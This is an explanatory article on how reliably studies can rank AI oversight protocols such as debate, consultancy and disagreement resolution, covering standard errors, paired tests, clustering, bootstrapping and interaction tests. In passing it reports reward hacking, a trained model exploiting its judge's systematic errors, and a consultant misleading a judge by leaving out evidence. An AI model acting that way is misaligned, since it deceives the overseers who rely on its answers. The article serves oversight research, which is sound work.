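# How statistically reliable are reported reversals between AI oversight protocols?

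## Oversight protocols and what counts as a reversal

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Developers train language models partly by having a person, or another model standing in for one, rate answers, and then making highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works only if the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that on some tasks a person may be unable to do so even when given an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to find without help. They proposed that AI systems provide this help, with two of them arguing against each other in front of a human judge.

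Their proposal is one example of an oversight protocol, a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge, with or without help from stronger models or people, decides which answer is correct. Since 2023 several research groups have compared debate with simpler protocols, and some report that debate does better in one setting but the same or worse in another. How far to trust these reports is largely a statistical question, but answering it first requires knowing what researchers mean when they say that two protocols changed places.

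Researchers cannot yet run these experiments on a system that outperforms people at everything, so they create a smaller gap by pairing a judge with a stronger model, or with a model or person who has information the judge lacks. They use questions whose answers they already know. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use a small model to judge a larger one because they expect developers to do much the same, using last generation's model to rate the next. Their tasks are mathematics problems with checkable answers, which they withhold from the training they want to test. This matches the cases that matter, where developers will need a judge because they have no answer key.

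### One question under each protocol

In an invented example, a judge who has not read a long story about a stranded crew is asked why the engineer switches off the station's radio. The correct answer, option A, is that she does not want the crew to hear that the rescue ship has turned back. Option B is that she wants to save power for the heaters. Halfway through the story, she tells the crew that the heaters need every watt, and only her log, many pages later, shows that the batteries were almost full.

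In **direct question answering**, the judge sees the question and the two options and answers without help. This is close to guessing here, since both options are plausible.

In **debate**, two parties who have read the story argue before the judge, one for A and one for B. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates last three rounds. Both debaters write at the same time in each round, and read each other's arguments before the next. In our example, the defender of B quotes the line about the heaters, and the defender of A quotes the log. A software tool marks every quotation that matches the story word for word, so the judge can rely on the quoted words, though not on a debater's interpretation of them. After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.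 Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and in this example the defender of B does have the harder job once the log has been quoted.

In **consultancy**, a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose the answer, and half the time they choose the wrong one. A consultant who has to defend B will present the line about the heaters and not mention the log, so the judge learns about the batteries only if they think to ask. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which the rater hears from one expert who may be misleading them.

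In **open consultancy**, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed this protocol as a stronger baseline. A consultant who understood the log picks A, while one who missed it picks B and argues for it in good faith. Either way, the judge again hears only one side. This is closer to how people already use AI systems. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

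The choice between the two kinds of consultancy can decide which protocol wins. Suppose the judge reaches the right answer 90% of the time when the consultant defends it, and 40% of the time when the consultant defends the wrong one. Under assigned consultancy the judge's accuracy is the average of the two, 65%. Now let the consultant choose, and suppose it chooses correctly on 80% of questions. If nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. The judge has not improved at all. A debate protocol with 75% accuracy would beat assigned consultancy by ten points and lose to open consultancy by five. (The sum flatters open consultancy somewhat, because the questions that a consultant gets wrong are probably harder than the rest for the judge too.)

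Researchers disagree about which baseline is fair. Roger argues that anyone who wants answers from an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best simple alternative, and that making the expert defend an answer chosen by coin flip discards information. A researcher who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments replied under the post that, without the coin flip, a judge could score 90% just by agreeing with a model that is right 90% of the time. Starting both protocols from even odds makes it easier to see what supervision adds. Both points are sound, but they answer different questions, so a result "against consultancy" is hard to interpret without knowing which version of consultancy was used.

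The two sides in a debate usually defend opposite answers, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a variant in which a proposer offers its own solution and a critic may either attack it or agree with it.

### The standard experiment

Most of these studies share a design. The experimenters take a set of questions with known answers and cut each one down to two options. Khan and colleagues keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one; Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, generally keep the correct answer and a wrong one drawn at random, which on average should make for easier questions. They put the questions through each protocol, record the judge's final choice, and compute judge accuracy, the share of questions on which that choice is correct. For N questions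 it is

accuracy = (number of correct final verdicts) / N.

In assigned consultancy, Khan and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant arguing each side, and average the two accuracies. Each protocol gets a single percentage, and protocols are compared by the difference between their percentages.

The gap between judge and debaters can come from information or from ability. In the older studies, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, as with the story about the radio. This creates a clear gap even when judge and debaters are the same model, and it allows a useful upper benchmark, a judge who reads the whole text and answers alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues object that access to a text is a narrow stand-in for the ways a very capable system would differ from its supervisors, such as being better at mathematics or logic. So on many of their tasks, the judge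 and debaters see the same material, and the gap has to come from the judge being a weaker model.

Not every study fits the template. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, have no separate group of unaided judges. Each judge answers before and after the debate, and the first answer serves as the baseline. Elasky and colleagues use "direct QA" differently, to mean the judge model solving the whole problem by itself, and their judge marks a proposed solution as right or wrong instead of picking between two options. A judge that approves everything will have high accuracy when most of the proposed solutions are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, a score for right/wrong verdicts that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, regardless of how many there are of each.

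### Four claims, one of them a reversal

A condition is one setting of whatever the experimenters vary while keeping the protocols the same, such as a particular judge or a type of question (reading or mathematics). Let *d*₁ be the accuracy of debate minus the accuracy of direct question answering in the first condition, and *d*₂ the same difference in the second. A reversal occurs when *d*₁ and *d*₂ have opposite signs. The interaction, *d*₁ − *d*₂, is the amount by which debate's advantage changes between the conditions.

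People who write about these experiments often describe three other findings as reversals. The table gives an example of each, with invented accuracies in per cent.

| Claim | First condition | Second condition | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of the difference changes | Debate 75, direct question answering 60 (+15) | Debate 68, direct question answering 74 (−6) | Yes |
| The difference shrinks | Debate 75, direct question answering 60 (+15) | Debate 78, direct question answering 75 (+3) | No |
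| The difference is significant in one condition only | 500 questions: debate 72, direct question answering 66 (+6, interval +2 to +10) | 100 questions: debate 72, direct question answering 66 (+6, interval −4 to +16) | No |
| Two studies disagree | Study 1: debate 75, assigned consultancy 65 (+10) | Study 2: debate 75, open consultancy 80 (−5) | No |

When a difference shrinks, there is an interaction (12 points in the table), but debate is still the better protocol in both conditions. Some shrinkage is almost inevitable. A judge who already gets 95% of questions right alone cannot gain more than five points from any protocol, so easier questions or a stronger judge will tend to reduce the leading protocol's advantage. A smaller advantage can still matter in practice, even though the ranking is unchanged, because debate needs two debaters and several rounds of text, and a three-point gain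 may not justify that effort.

The significance example is the most likely to mislead. A difference is statistically significant at the usual level when its 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. In the table, debate leads by exactly six points in both conditions, so the interaction is zero. The conditions differ only in the number of questions, which changes the width of the interval. (The intervals assume that exactly one protocol is right on a quarter of the questions.) A summary such as "debate helps on reading but not on mathematics" can result from a difference in the number of questions alone.

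The two disagreeing studies in the table compare different pairs of protocols, and by the arithmetic above, a change of baseline is enough to produce both numbers with the same judge. Even when the protocols share a name, two studies normally differ in their questions, models, prompts and judges all at once, so a change of sign between them cannot be attributed to any one of these. Elasky and colleagues decline to fully reconcile the earlier debate results for this reason. Such a disagreement is a good reason to run an experiment that varies one thing at a time, but it is weak evidence about what that experiment would find.

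A reversal is defined by true accuracies, the ones an unlimited supply of similar questions would give, but a study can only estimate these. In a small sample, a true lead of two points can easily show up as a deficit of three, so an observed change of sign needs a formal test before anyone calls it a reversal. Carro and colleagues also write of "belief reversals", but they mean a judge changing their mind after a debate, not a change in the ranking of protocols.

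### Where researchers have looked for reversals

The candidate reversals fall under four conditions. The most familiar is the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared protocols on nine tasks, from reading comprehension to mathematics and questions about images. The second is the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a more cooperative protocol under judges of different strength, and Carro and colleagues compared human judges with language models. The third is the debater, which Michael and colleagues varied by using skilled human debaters in some sessions and GPT-4 in others. The fourth is information, meaning whether the judge can see what the debaters see.

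In practice, these conditions vary together. Tasks with a hidden text are mostly reading tasks, and those without one are mostly reasoning tasks, so a change of sign between the two groups could come from the subject matter or from hiding the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues partly address this with a set of very difficult science questions in two versions, one with an article that only the debaters can read and one with no article. Elasky and colleagues compare pairs of models, but both the debater and the judge change from one pair to the next.

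### What a wrong ranking costs

A developer choosing a protocol for a new kind of task will usually have no answer key for it, and must rely on how protocols ranked in experiments on tasks that have one. Suppose the developer adopts debate because it did better on reading questions, but on the new task it is six percentage points less accurate than letting the judge answer alone, as in the first row of the table. Debate would then produce about 600 more errors over 10,000 judgments, and they would go unnoticed without an answer key.

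A judge's errors can do more damage during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors, so its reward rises while its answers get worse. Elasky and colleagues note that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that faulty reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a deserved reward.

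A developer who believes in a reversal that doesn't exist can also make bad decisions. They might stop using debate for mathematics tasks based on a hundred questions, or build a system that sends each type of task to a different protocol, even though one protocol was better on every type of task.

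## How precisely a small question set measures a protocol

Suppose a judge reads debates on 128 questions and answers about 70% correctly. On another 128 questions of the same kind, the same judge and debaters would get a slightly different percentage. The standard error is the typical distance between such a percentage and the one an unlimited supply of questions would give. An experiment cannot reliably rank two protocols whose true accuracies differ by much less than the standard error.

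*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate standard errors for language model tests, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. A standard error computed on reading questions therefore applies to other reading questions, but not to mathematics questions.

### One accuracy and the gap between two

Score each question 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the true accuracy is *p*, the average score is *p*. Squaring leaves both 1 and 0 unchanged, so the average squared score is also *p*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over N independent questions divides the variance by N, so

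standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / N).

For 128 questions with 70% answered correctly, the standard error is √(0.21 / 128) = 0.0405, or about 4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 78%.

Suppose a second protocol also scores about 70%, on a separate set of 128 questions. The variances of the two accuracies add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.05 = 5.7 points, and the 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way. Debate would have to beat the other protocol by more than about 11 points for the interval to exclude zero. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions.

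### Using the same questions for both protocols

Most studies put the same questions through every protocol, which allows a paired comparison. Let *b* be the share of questions that only debate gets right, and *c* the share that only direct question answering gets right. Debate's lead is *d* = *b* − *c*, and the discordant share is *b* + *c*. On each question, the difference between the two scores is +1, −1 or 0. Its square is 1 on the discordant questions and 0 on the rest, so the average square is *b* + *c*, and

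paired standard error = √((*b* + *c* − *d*²) / N).

In an invented example with 128 questions, both protocols are right on 74 and both are wrong on 22. Debate alone is right on 20, and direct question answering alone is right on 12. Debate leads by 8 questions, or 6.3 points. The paired standard error is 4.4 points, so the interval extends 8.6 points either way. A reader who had only the two accuracies (73.4% and 67.2%) and treated them as independent would get an interval of 11.2 points either way.

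The gain depends on how often the two protocols fail on the same questions. The table shows this for 128 questions when both protocols are 70% accurate.

| How the errors overlap | Discordant share | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same questions | 10% | 2.8 points | ±5.5 |
| Partly the same questions | 21% | 4.1 points | ±7.9 |
| Unrelated | 42% | 5.7 points | ±11.2 |
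| As little as possible | 60% | 6.8 points | ±13.4 |

If the two protocols' errors are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the uncertainty. If one protocol tends to succeed where the other fails, the true uncertainty is larger than the unpaired formula gives. This could happen with a consultant who talks the judge out of their first impression whether or not it was right.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the paired variance for more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that on many tests it is close to *p*(1 − *p*). For 70% accuracy, this corresponds to the 21% row of the table. But on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, Wang found noise closer to the level for unrelated errors, because guesses on the same question have little in common. This exception matters for oversight experiments because a weak judge choosing between two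 options may guess often.

Readers can compute a paired standard error only if researchers publish the verdict on each question, or at least the share of questions that exactly one of the two protocols got right. With only the two accuracies and the number of questions, readers can compute only the unpaired standard error. Miller recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors, along with the correlation between the scores.

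### Questions, transcripts and verdicts

Chance affects the debates and the judge's verdicts as well as the difficulty of the questions. In the story about the engineer and the radio, the defender of the correct answer might find the log in the first round of one debate and miss it in another. A judge that reads the same transcript twice may also give two different verdicts. A study that runs each question once cannot separate these sources of variation.

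To separate the sources, imagine rerunning everything many times. Let *Q* be the variance, from question to question, of the judge's long-run accuracy. Let *T* be the variance that comes from the transcript, meaning how much the judge's chance of being right varies between debates on the same question. Let *V* be the variance of repeated verdicts on one transcript. With *k* transcripts per question and *m* verdicts per transcript,

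variance of the accuracy = (*Q* + *T*/*k* + *V*/(*km*)) / N.

When *k* and *m* are both 1, the three parts add up to *p*(1 − *p*), and the formula reduces to the simple one above.

In a hypothetical example, a protocol scores 70% on 128 questions, with *Q* = 0.07, *T* = 0.06 and *V* = 0.08. One transcript and one verdict per question give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Collecting five verdicts on the same transcript lowers it to 3.4. Generating five transcripts, with one verdict on each, lowers it to 2.8, because this averages out random variation in the debaters' arguments as well as in the judge's verdicts. More transcripts cannot bring it below 2.3, because only adding questions reduces the contribution from *Q*.

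The extra transcripts do not count as extra questions. A researcher who treated the 640 verdicts as independent would report a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 2.8. The correct procedure is to average the verdicts within each question, then compute the standard error across the 128 averages.

Miller works through a simpler case that makes no distinction between transcript and verdict. If question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. For the difference between two protocols, the same reasoning gives

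variance of the difference = (*W* + *S*₁/*k*₁ + *S*₂/*k*₂) / N.

Here *W* is the variance, across questions, of one protocol's true advantage over the other. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the rerun variances of the two protocols, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of reruns. If debate helps by a similar amount on every question, *W* is small and most of the noise comes from the runs, so repeating them greatly reduces that noise.

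Wang's measurements suggest that this is common when language models answer questions themselves. For most pairs of models, rerunning added more noise than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to rerunning. Wang also gives the example of a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Another model's score must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

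These figures come from models solving problems, and debates could behave differently. A transcript contains many choices by two debaters, which may add noise, but both sides get several chances to raise the decisive point, which may reduce it. To find out, a study needs at least two transcripts per question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studies changes in a model's behaviour after further training. As a simple check, Kaplan compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise. An oversight study could do the same by running debate twice on the same questions and comparing the two runs.

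If a model judge answers in a single word, researchers can record the probability it assigns to each option instead of sampling one verdict. This removes the verdict noise but leaves the transcript noise. Setting the judge's sampling temperature (which controls how random its output is) to zero makes it always give the same verdict, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. In his true/false example, a question the model answers correctly 55% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 45% question becomes one it always gets wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning cannot average it away.

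### Noise that more questions do not remove

All the formulas so far hold the judge model and the wording of its instructions fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates the uncertainty when a conclusion is meant to hold for other reasonable choices too. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included variation across these choices, so intervals that account for this variation were roughly two to three times as wide.

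Collecting more data can make this worse. Messing scored comparisons between chatbots from the public site Chatbot Arena with several judge models and prompts. An interval based on a single judge and prompt should contain the average over all judges and prompts 95% of the time. It came reasonably close with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for one judge and prompt, which differed from the average.

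The largest source of variance in the average score differed between applications. For 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions.

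These shares do not apply directly to a comparison of protocols. If one judge is three points less accurate than another under every protocol, switching judges changes all the accuracies but not the differences between them. Those differences change only if switching judges affects one protocol more than another, which a study with one judge cannot measure.

Some researchers rerun a fixed set of questions several times and report only the spread between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks whose published intervals are calculated this way. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Intervals that also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model separated none.

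### Several questions on one story, several verdicts from one person

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about each text, and a confusing text can make all of its questions hard. Human judges usually give many verdicts each, and a careful judge will tend to be right on most of them. Results therefore come in clusters, and a second result from the same cluster adds less information than a result from a new cluster.

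Miller corrects for this by adding up, within every cluster, the products of each pair of questions' deviations from the average. If all clusters contain *m* questions and any two results in a cluster have correlation *r*, the correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Suppose the 128 questions come from 16 stories with 8 questions each, and *r* is only 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1.7, and the interval around 70% widens from 8 points either way to about 10. The set is as informative as 75 independent questions.

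The effect of correcting for clustering varies widely between question sets. In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, a set of school reading questions, and by 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. On MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the factor was 1.88.

Human experiments also have to account for clustering by person. A model can judge a question under debate and then again under consultancy with no memory of the first time, but a person who has read the debate remembers it. Different people therefore have to judge the same question under different protocols, so the comparison is paired by question but not by judge. Differences in the judges' general skill largely cancel out if each person judges equally often under each protocol. But if one group judges debates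 and another judges consultancies, a difference between the groups cannot be told apart from a difference between the protocols. Judgments can also be clustered by both person and story, when each person reads several stories and several people read each story. Correcting only for the stories then misses the dependence between judgments made by the same person.

### Where the normal approximation fails

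Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors assumes that the possible results follow a bell curve. This works well when there are many questions and accuracy is near the middle of the scale, but it can be badly wrong on small sets. A judge that gets 19 out of 20 questions right has an interval of about 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true accuracy were known to be 100%.

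The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed one. It includes every accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20, from 84% to 100%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers this method and the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities.

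Wang treats the normal approximation as usable from about 100 questions. This can be too optimistic for a paired comparison, because only the discordant questions, where the two protocols' results differ, help show which protocol is better. Suppose debate and another protocol agree on 117 of 128 questions, and debate wins 9 of the other 11. Debate leads by 5.5 points, and the approximate interval runs from 0.5 to 10.5, which excludes zero. But an exact test finds no significant difference at the usual 5% level, because 11 coin flips would come out at least as lopsided as 9 to 2, in either direction, 6.5% of the time. Chandrahas switches to this exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 discordant questions.

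### Bootstrapping a ranking

The chance that a real advantage appears reversed in a sample depends on its size relative to the standard error. Suppose debate is truly 3 points better than direct question answering, and the standard error of the difference is 4 points. Debate will score lower in the sample whenever chance reduces its lead by more than 3 points, or 0.75 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, this happens in about 23% of samples.

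Longer rankings are even less reliable. If three protocols are truly spaced 3 points apart, their errors are independent, and each difference has a standard error of 4 points, only about 56% of samples will put all three in the right order.

The bootstrap estimates how stable an observed ranking is by using the study's own questions as a stand-in for the larger pool:

1. Make a table with one row per question and one column per protocol, and enter whether each verdict was right. If there are several transcripts per question, enter the average.
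2. Draw N rows at random with replacement, so that some questions appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep each row whole, which preserves the pairing.
3. Compute every protocol's accuracy on the redrawn questions and rank the protocols.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Count how often each order appears. For the difference between any two protocols, the middle 95% of the redrawn values gives an interval.

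If the questions come in clusters, step 2 has to draw all the rows for a story or person together instead of drawing single rows. The bootstrap accounts for chance variation in transcripts and verdicts because these differ from row to row. It cannot measure how much the result depends on the choice of judge model, which is the same in every row. It also cannot correct for a very small sample, since if all 20 verdicts are correct, every redraw will also be 20 out of 20.

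Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages because the formulas give the same answer. Wang shows that for two systems, the bootstrap also agrees closely with a sign test, which counts each system's wins on the questions where their results differ. The bootstrap is more useful for ranking three or more protocols, where no equally simple formula exists.

These percentages are easy to overrate. A protocol that leads by 3 points with a standard error of 4 will stay ahead in about 77% of redraws, but that doesn't mean it is 77% likely to be better. Even when two protocols are equally good, in about one study in five one of them will stay ahead in more than 90% of redraws. The order of two protocols has to hold in about 97.5% of redraws to meet the usual standard of significance.

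### Debate, disagreement resolution and double consultancy

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* is a good test of these tools because it ranks three protocols on modest-sized question sets. All three start with two strong models, the consultants, that have given different answers to a multiple-choice question. Debate lasts five rounds. In disagreement resolution, each consultant identifies the points of conflict, says whose argument is stronger on each, and may adopt the other's answer. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then accepts or rejects the result. In double consultancy, the consultants argue separately and the judge reads both arguments.

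The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start, which left 620 questions across two pairs of consultants and three expert-level question sets: GPQA (graduate science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the reported accuracies in per cent. The 95% intervals come from applying the unpaired formula to the accuracies and question counts, so they are somewhat too wide if the protocols tend to fail on the same questions.

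| Consultants, questions (N) | Judge | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Resolution minus debate | Resolution minus double consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA (126) | GPT-4o-mini | 60.9 | 63.9 | 67.5 | +3.6 (−8 to +15) | +6.6 (−5 to +18) |
| | Gemma | 52.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | +15.9 (+4 to +28) | +13.7 (+2 to +26) |
| Same consultants, SuperGPQA (153) | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 68.3 | 64.7 | −3.6 (−14 to +7) | −2.0 (−13 to +9) |
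| | Gemma | 61.4 | 52.0 | 64.7 | +12.7 (+2 to +24) | +3.3 (−8 to +14) |
| Same consultants, HLE (88) | GPT-4o-mini | 58.0 | 34.7 | 38.6 | +3.9 (−10 to +18) | −19.4 (−34 to −5) |
| | Gemma | 56.8 | 44.3 | 37.5 | −6.8 (−21 to +8) | −19.3 (−34 to −5) |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, GPQA (101) | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 | +8.0 (−4 to +20) | +10.5 (−2 to +23) |
| | Gemma | 45.2 | 46.8 | 74.3 | +27.5 (+15 to +40) | +29.1 (+16 to +42) |
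| Same consultants, SuperGPQA (72) | GPT-4o-mini | 52.8 | 41.7 | 66.2 | +24.5 (+8 to +41) | +13.4 (−3 to +29) |
| | Gemma | 56.9 | 46.2 | 66.7 | +20.5 (+5 to +36) | +9.8 (−6 to +26) |
| Same consultants, HLE (80) | GPT-4o-mini | 51.2 | 32.6 | 58.8 | +26.2 (+11 to +41) | +7.6 (−8 to +23) |
| | Gemma | 55.0 | 41.3 | 62.5 | +21.2 (+6 to +36) | +7.5 (−8 to +23) |

Each accuracy figure is uncertain by 7 to 12 points either way. The study's main finding is that disagreement resolution beats debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and its bootstrap intervals exclude zero in eight of them. The unpaired intervals exclude zero in seven of those eight. The exception is the 8-point lead on GPQA with GLM and Kimi, where the bootstrap result implies a standard error below about 4.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the unpaired calculation. Pairing may explain the smaller error, and it may also have helped that the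 researchers ran each debate in both speaking orders and averaged the results.

The 12 conditions are not 12 independent confirmations, because both judges saw the same questions. The judges also score almost the same under disagreement resolution, which follows from how the protocol works. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607. The judge's verdicts therefore add very little noise, and the score depends almost entirely on the consultants' conversation. The judge matters much more in debate. With GLM and Kimi on GPQA, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemma lowers accuracy by 22 points under debate and by 3 points under disagreement resolution.

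Averaging over question sets and judges gives more stable estimates. With GLM and Kimi, disagreement resolution leads debate by 21.3 points (interval 13 to 30) and double consultancy by 13.0 points (5 to 21). These intervals are cautious because they treat the two judges as if they added no independent information. Both exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the leads. Missing runs cannot explain them either. Six of the 72 SuperGPQA debates judged by GPT-4o-mini failed to complete, and the researchers left them out. Even with all six counted as correct, debate would reach only about 47%, against 66% for disagreement resolution.

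The ranking is much less certain with GPT-4o and Claude than with GLM and Kimi. Double consultancy scores 59.3%, disagreement resolution 56.5% and debate 52.2%. The interval for disagreement resolution minus debate runs from −3 to +11 percentage points, and the interval for disagreement resolution minus double consultancy runs from −10 to +4. In a normal approximation to the ranking bootstrap, the observed order of all three holds in about 66% of redraws, compared with about 97% for the order observed with GLM and Kimi.

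Double consultancy's lead over debate is more consistent. The study describes the interactive protocols as generally better than double consultancy, but debate scores lower on average with each pair of consultants, by 7.1 and 8.3 points. The interval for each difference just reaches zero. Combining the two pairs gives a lead of 7.7 points, with an interval of about 2 to 13 if their question sets share few questions.

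All three protocols clearly beat the unaided judge, whose accuracy was between 11% and 26%. Much of that gap arises because the unaided judge chooses from the full list of options, while the consultants narrow it to two, one of them correct. Tossing a coin between the two would score 50%, and debate averages 49.2%. Always siding with the stronger consultant would score about 65%, slightly more than the 62.1% average for disagreement resolution.

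The researchers also repeated the comparison on subsets in which each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then led debate in 11 of 12 conditions, but these subsets reuse the same questions, so this is not a replication. When GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-4o and Claude on SuperGPQA, disagreement resolution went from trailing debate by 3.6 points to leading it by 9. Part of that change may be noise, and part may come from removing questions on which Claude was right.

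With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the researchers also added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges on each question set by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. Each figure averages three question sets and has an unpaired interval of roughly 7 points either way, so none of the three clearly differs from zero.

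The clearest reversal is between disagreement resolution and double consultancy. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants and Gemma as the judge, disagreement resolution scores 13.7 points higher on GPQA and 19.3 points lower on HLE. The intervals for both differences exclude zero, but they are not corrected for the number of differences in the table.

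## Testing whether two protocols changed places

In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with assigned consultancy twice, once with people doing the arguing and once with GPT-4. With people, judges reached 84% accuracy under debate and 74% under consultancy. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that if the two protocols were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. With GPT-4, judges reached 78% under debate and 80% under consultancy, not a significant difference. Calling this a reversal, or even concluding that debate helps only when the debaters are good enough, requires testing whether the two differences differ from each other, and neither p-value measures that.

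### Significant in one condition only

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, warn that a large change in significance can correspond to a small change in the underlying effect, well within the range of chance. Gelman's earlier blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), gives an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is clearly not. The difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

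The problem extends beyond results close to the 5% line. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If the two experiments are equally precise, their estimates again differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

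Researchers often make this mistake, even about their main findings. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. Only 48 backed the claim with a suitable test. In 111, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated a significant result in one but not the other as evidence of a difference. In another 18, they had tested the interaction, found it non-significant, and claimed a difference anyway.

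### The interaction and its standard error

The right quantity to test is the interaction, the change in debate's lead from one condition to the other. When the conditions use separate questions and judges, the variances of the two leads add:

standard error of the interaction = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The interaction's standard error is always larger than that of either lead, and it is 1.41 times as large if the two leads are equally precise. Each lead is already a difference between two accuracies, so the interaction combines the sampling error of four. In the earlier example of 128 questions per protocol, an unpaired lead has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 8.1 points. Debate could go from leading by 8 points to trailing by 6, and the 95% interval for the interaction would still include zero.

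The gap between two protocols can also change significantly when neither protocol's lead is significant on its own. Suppose debate leads another protocol by 8 points in one condition and trails it by 8 in the other, with a standard error of 5 in each. Neither lead is significant, but the interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps, is 16 points with a standard error of 7.1, and that is significant. Someone who looked only at the separate tests would conclude that nothing had changed between the conditions.

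If both conditions use the same questions, as when two judge models read the same debates, a paired calculation is better. For each question, the researcher subtracts debate's advantage under one judge from its advantage under the other, then computes the standard error of these differences across questions. If a question's difficulty changes debate's advantage by the same amount under both judges, that effect cancels out.

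### A change in size or a change of sign

Even a significant interaction does not show that the protocols changed places, since debate's lead may only have shrunk. Statisticians call a change in only the size of an effect a quantitative interaction. If the sign changes too, the interaction is qualitative, or a crossover. Gail and Simon published the standard test for crossovers in 1985, with medical treatments and groups of patients in mind. They considered crossovers usually more important to doctors, since a treatment that helps one group may harm another.

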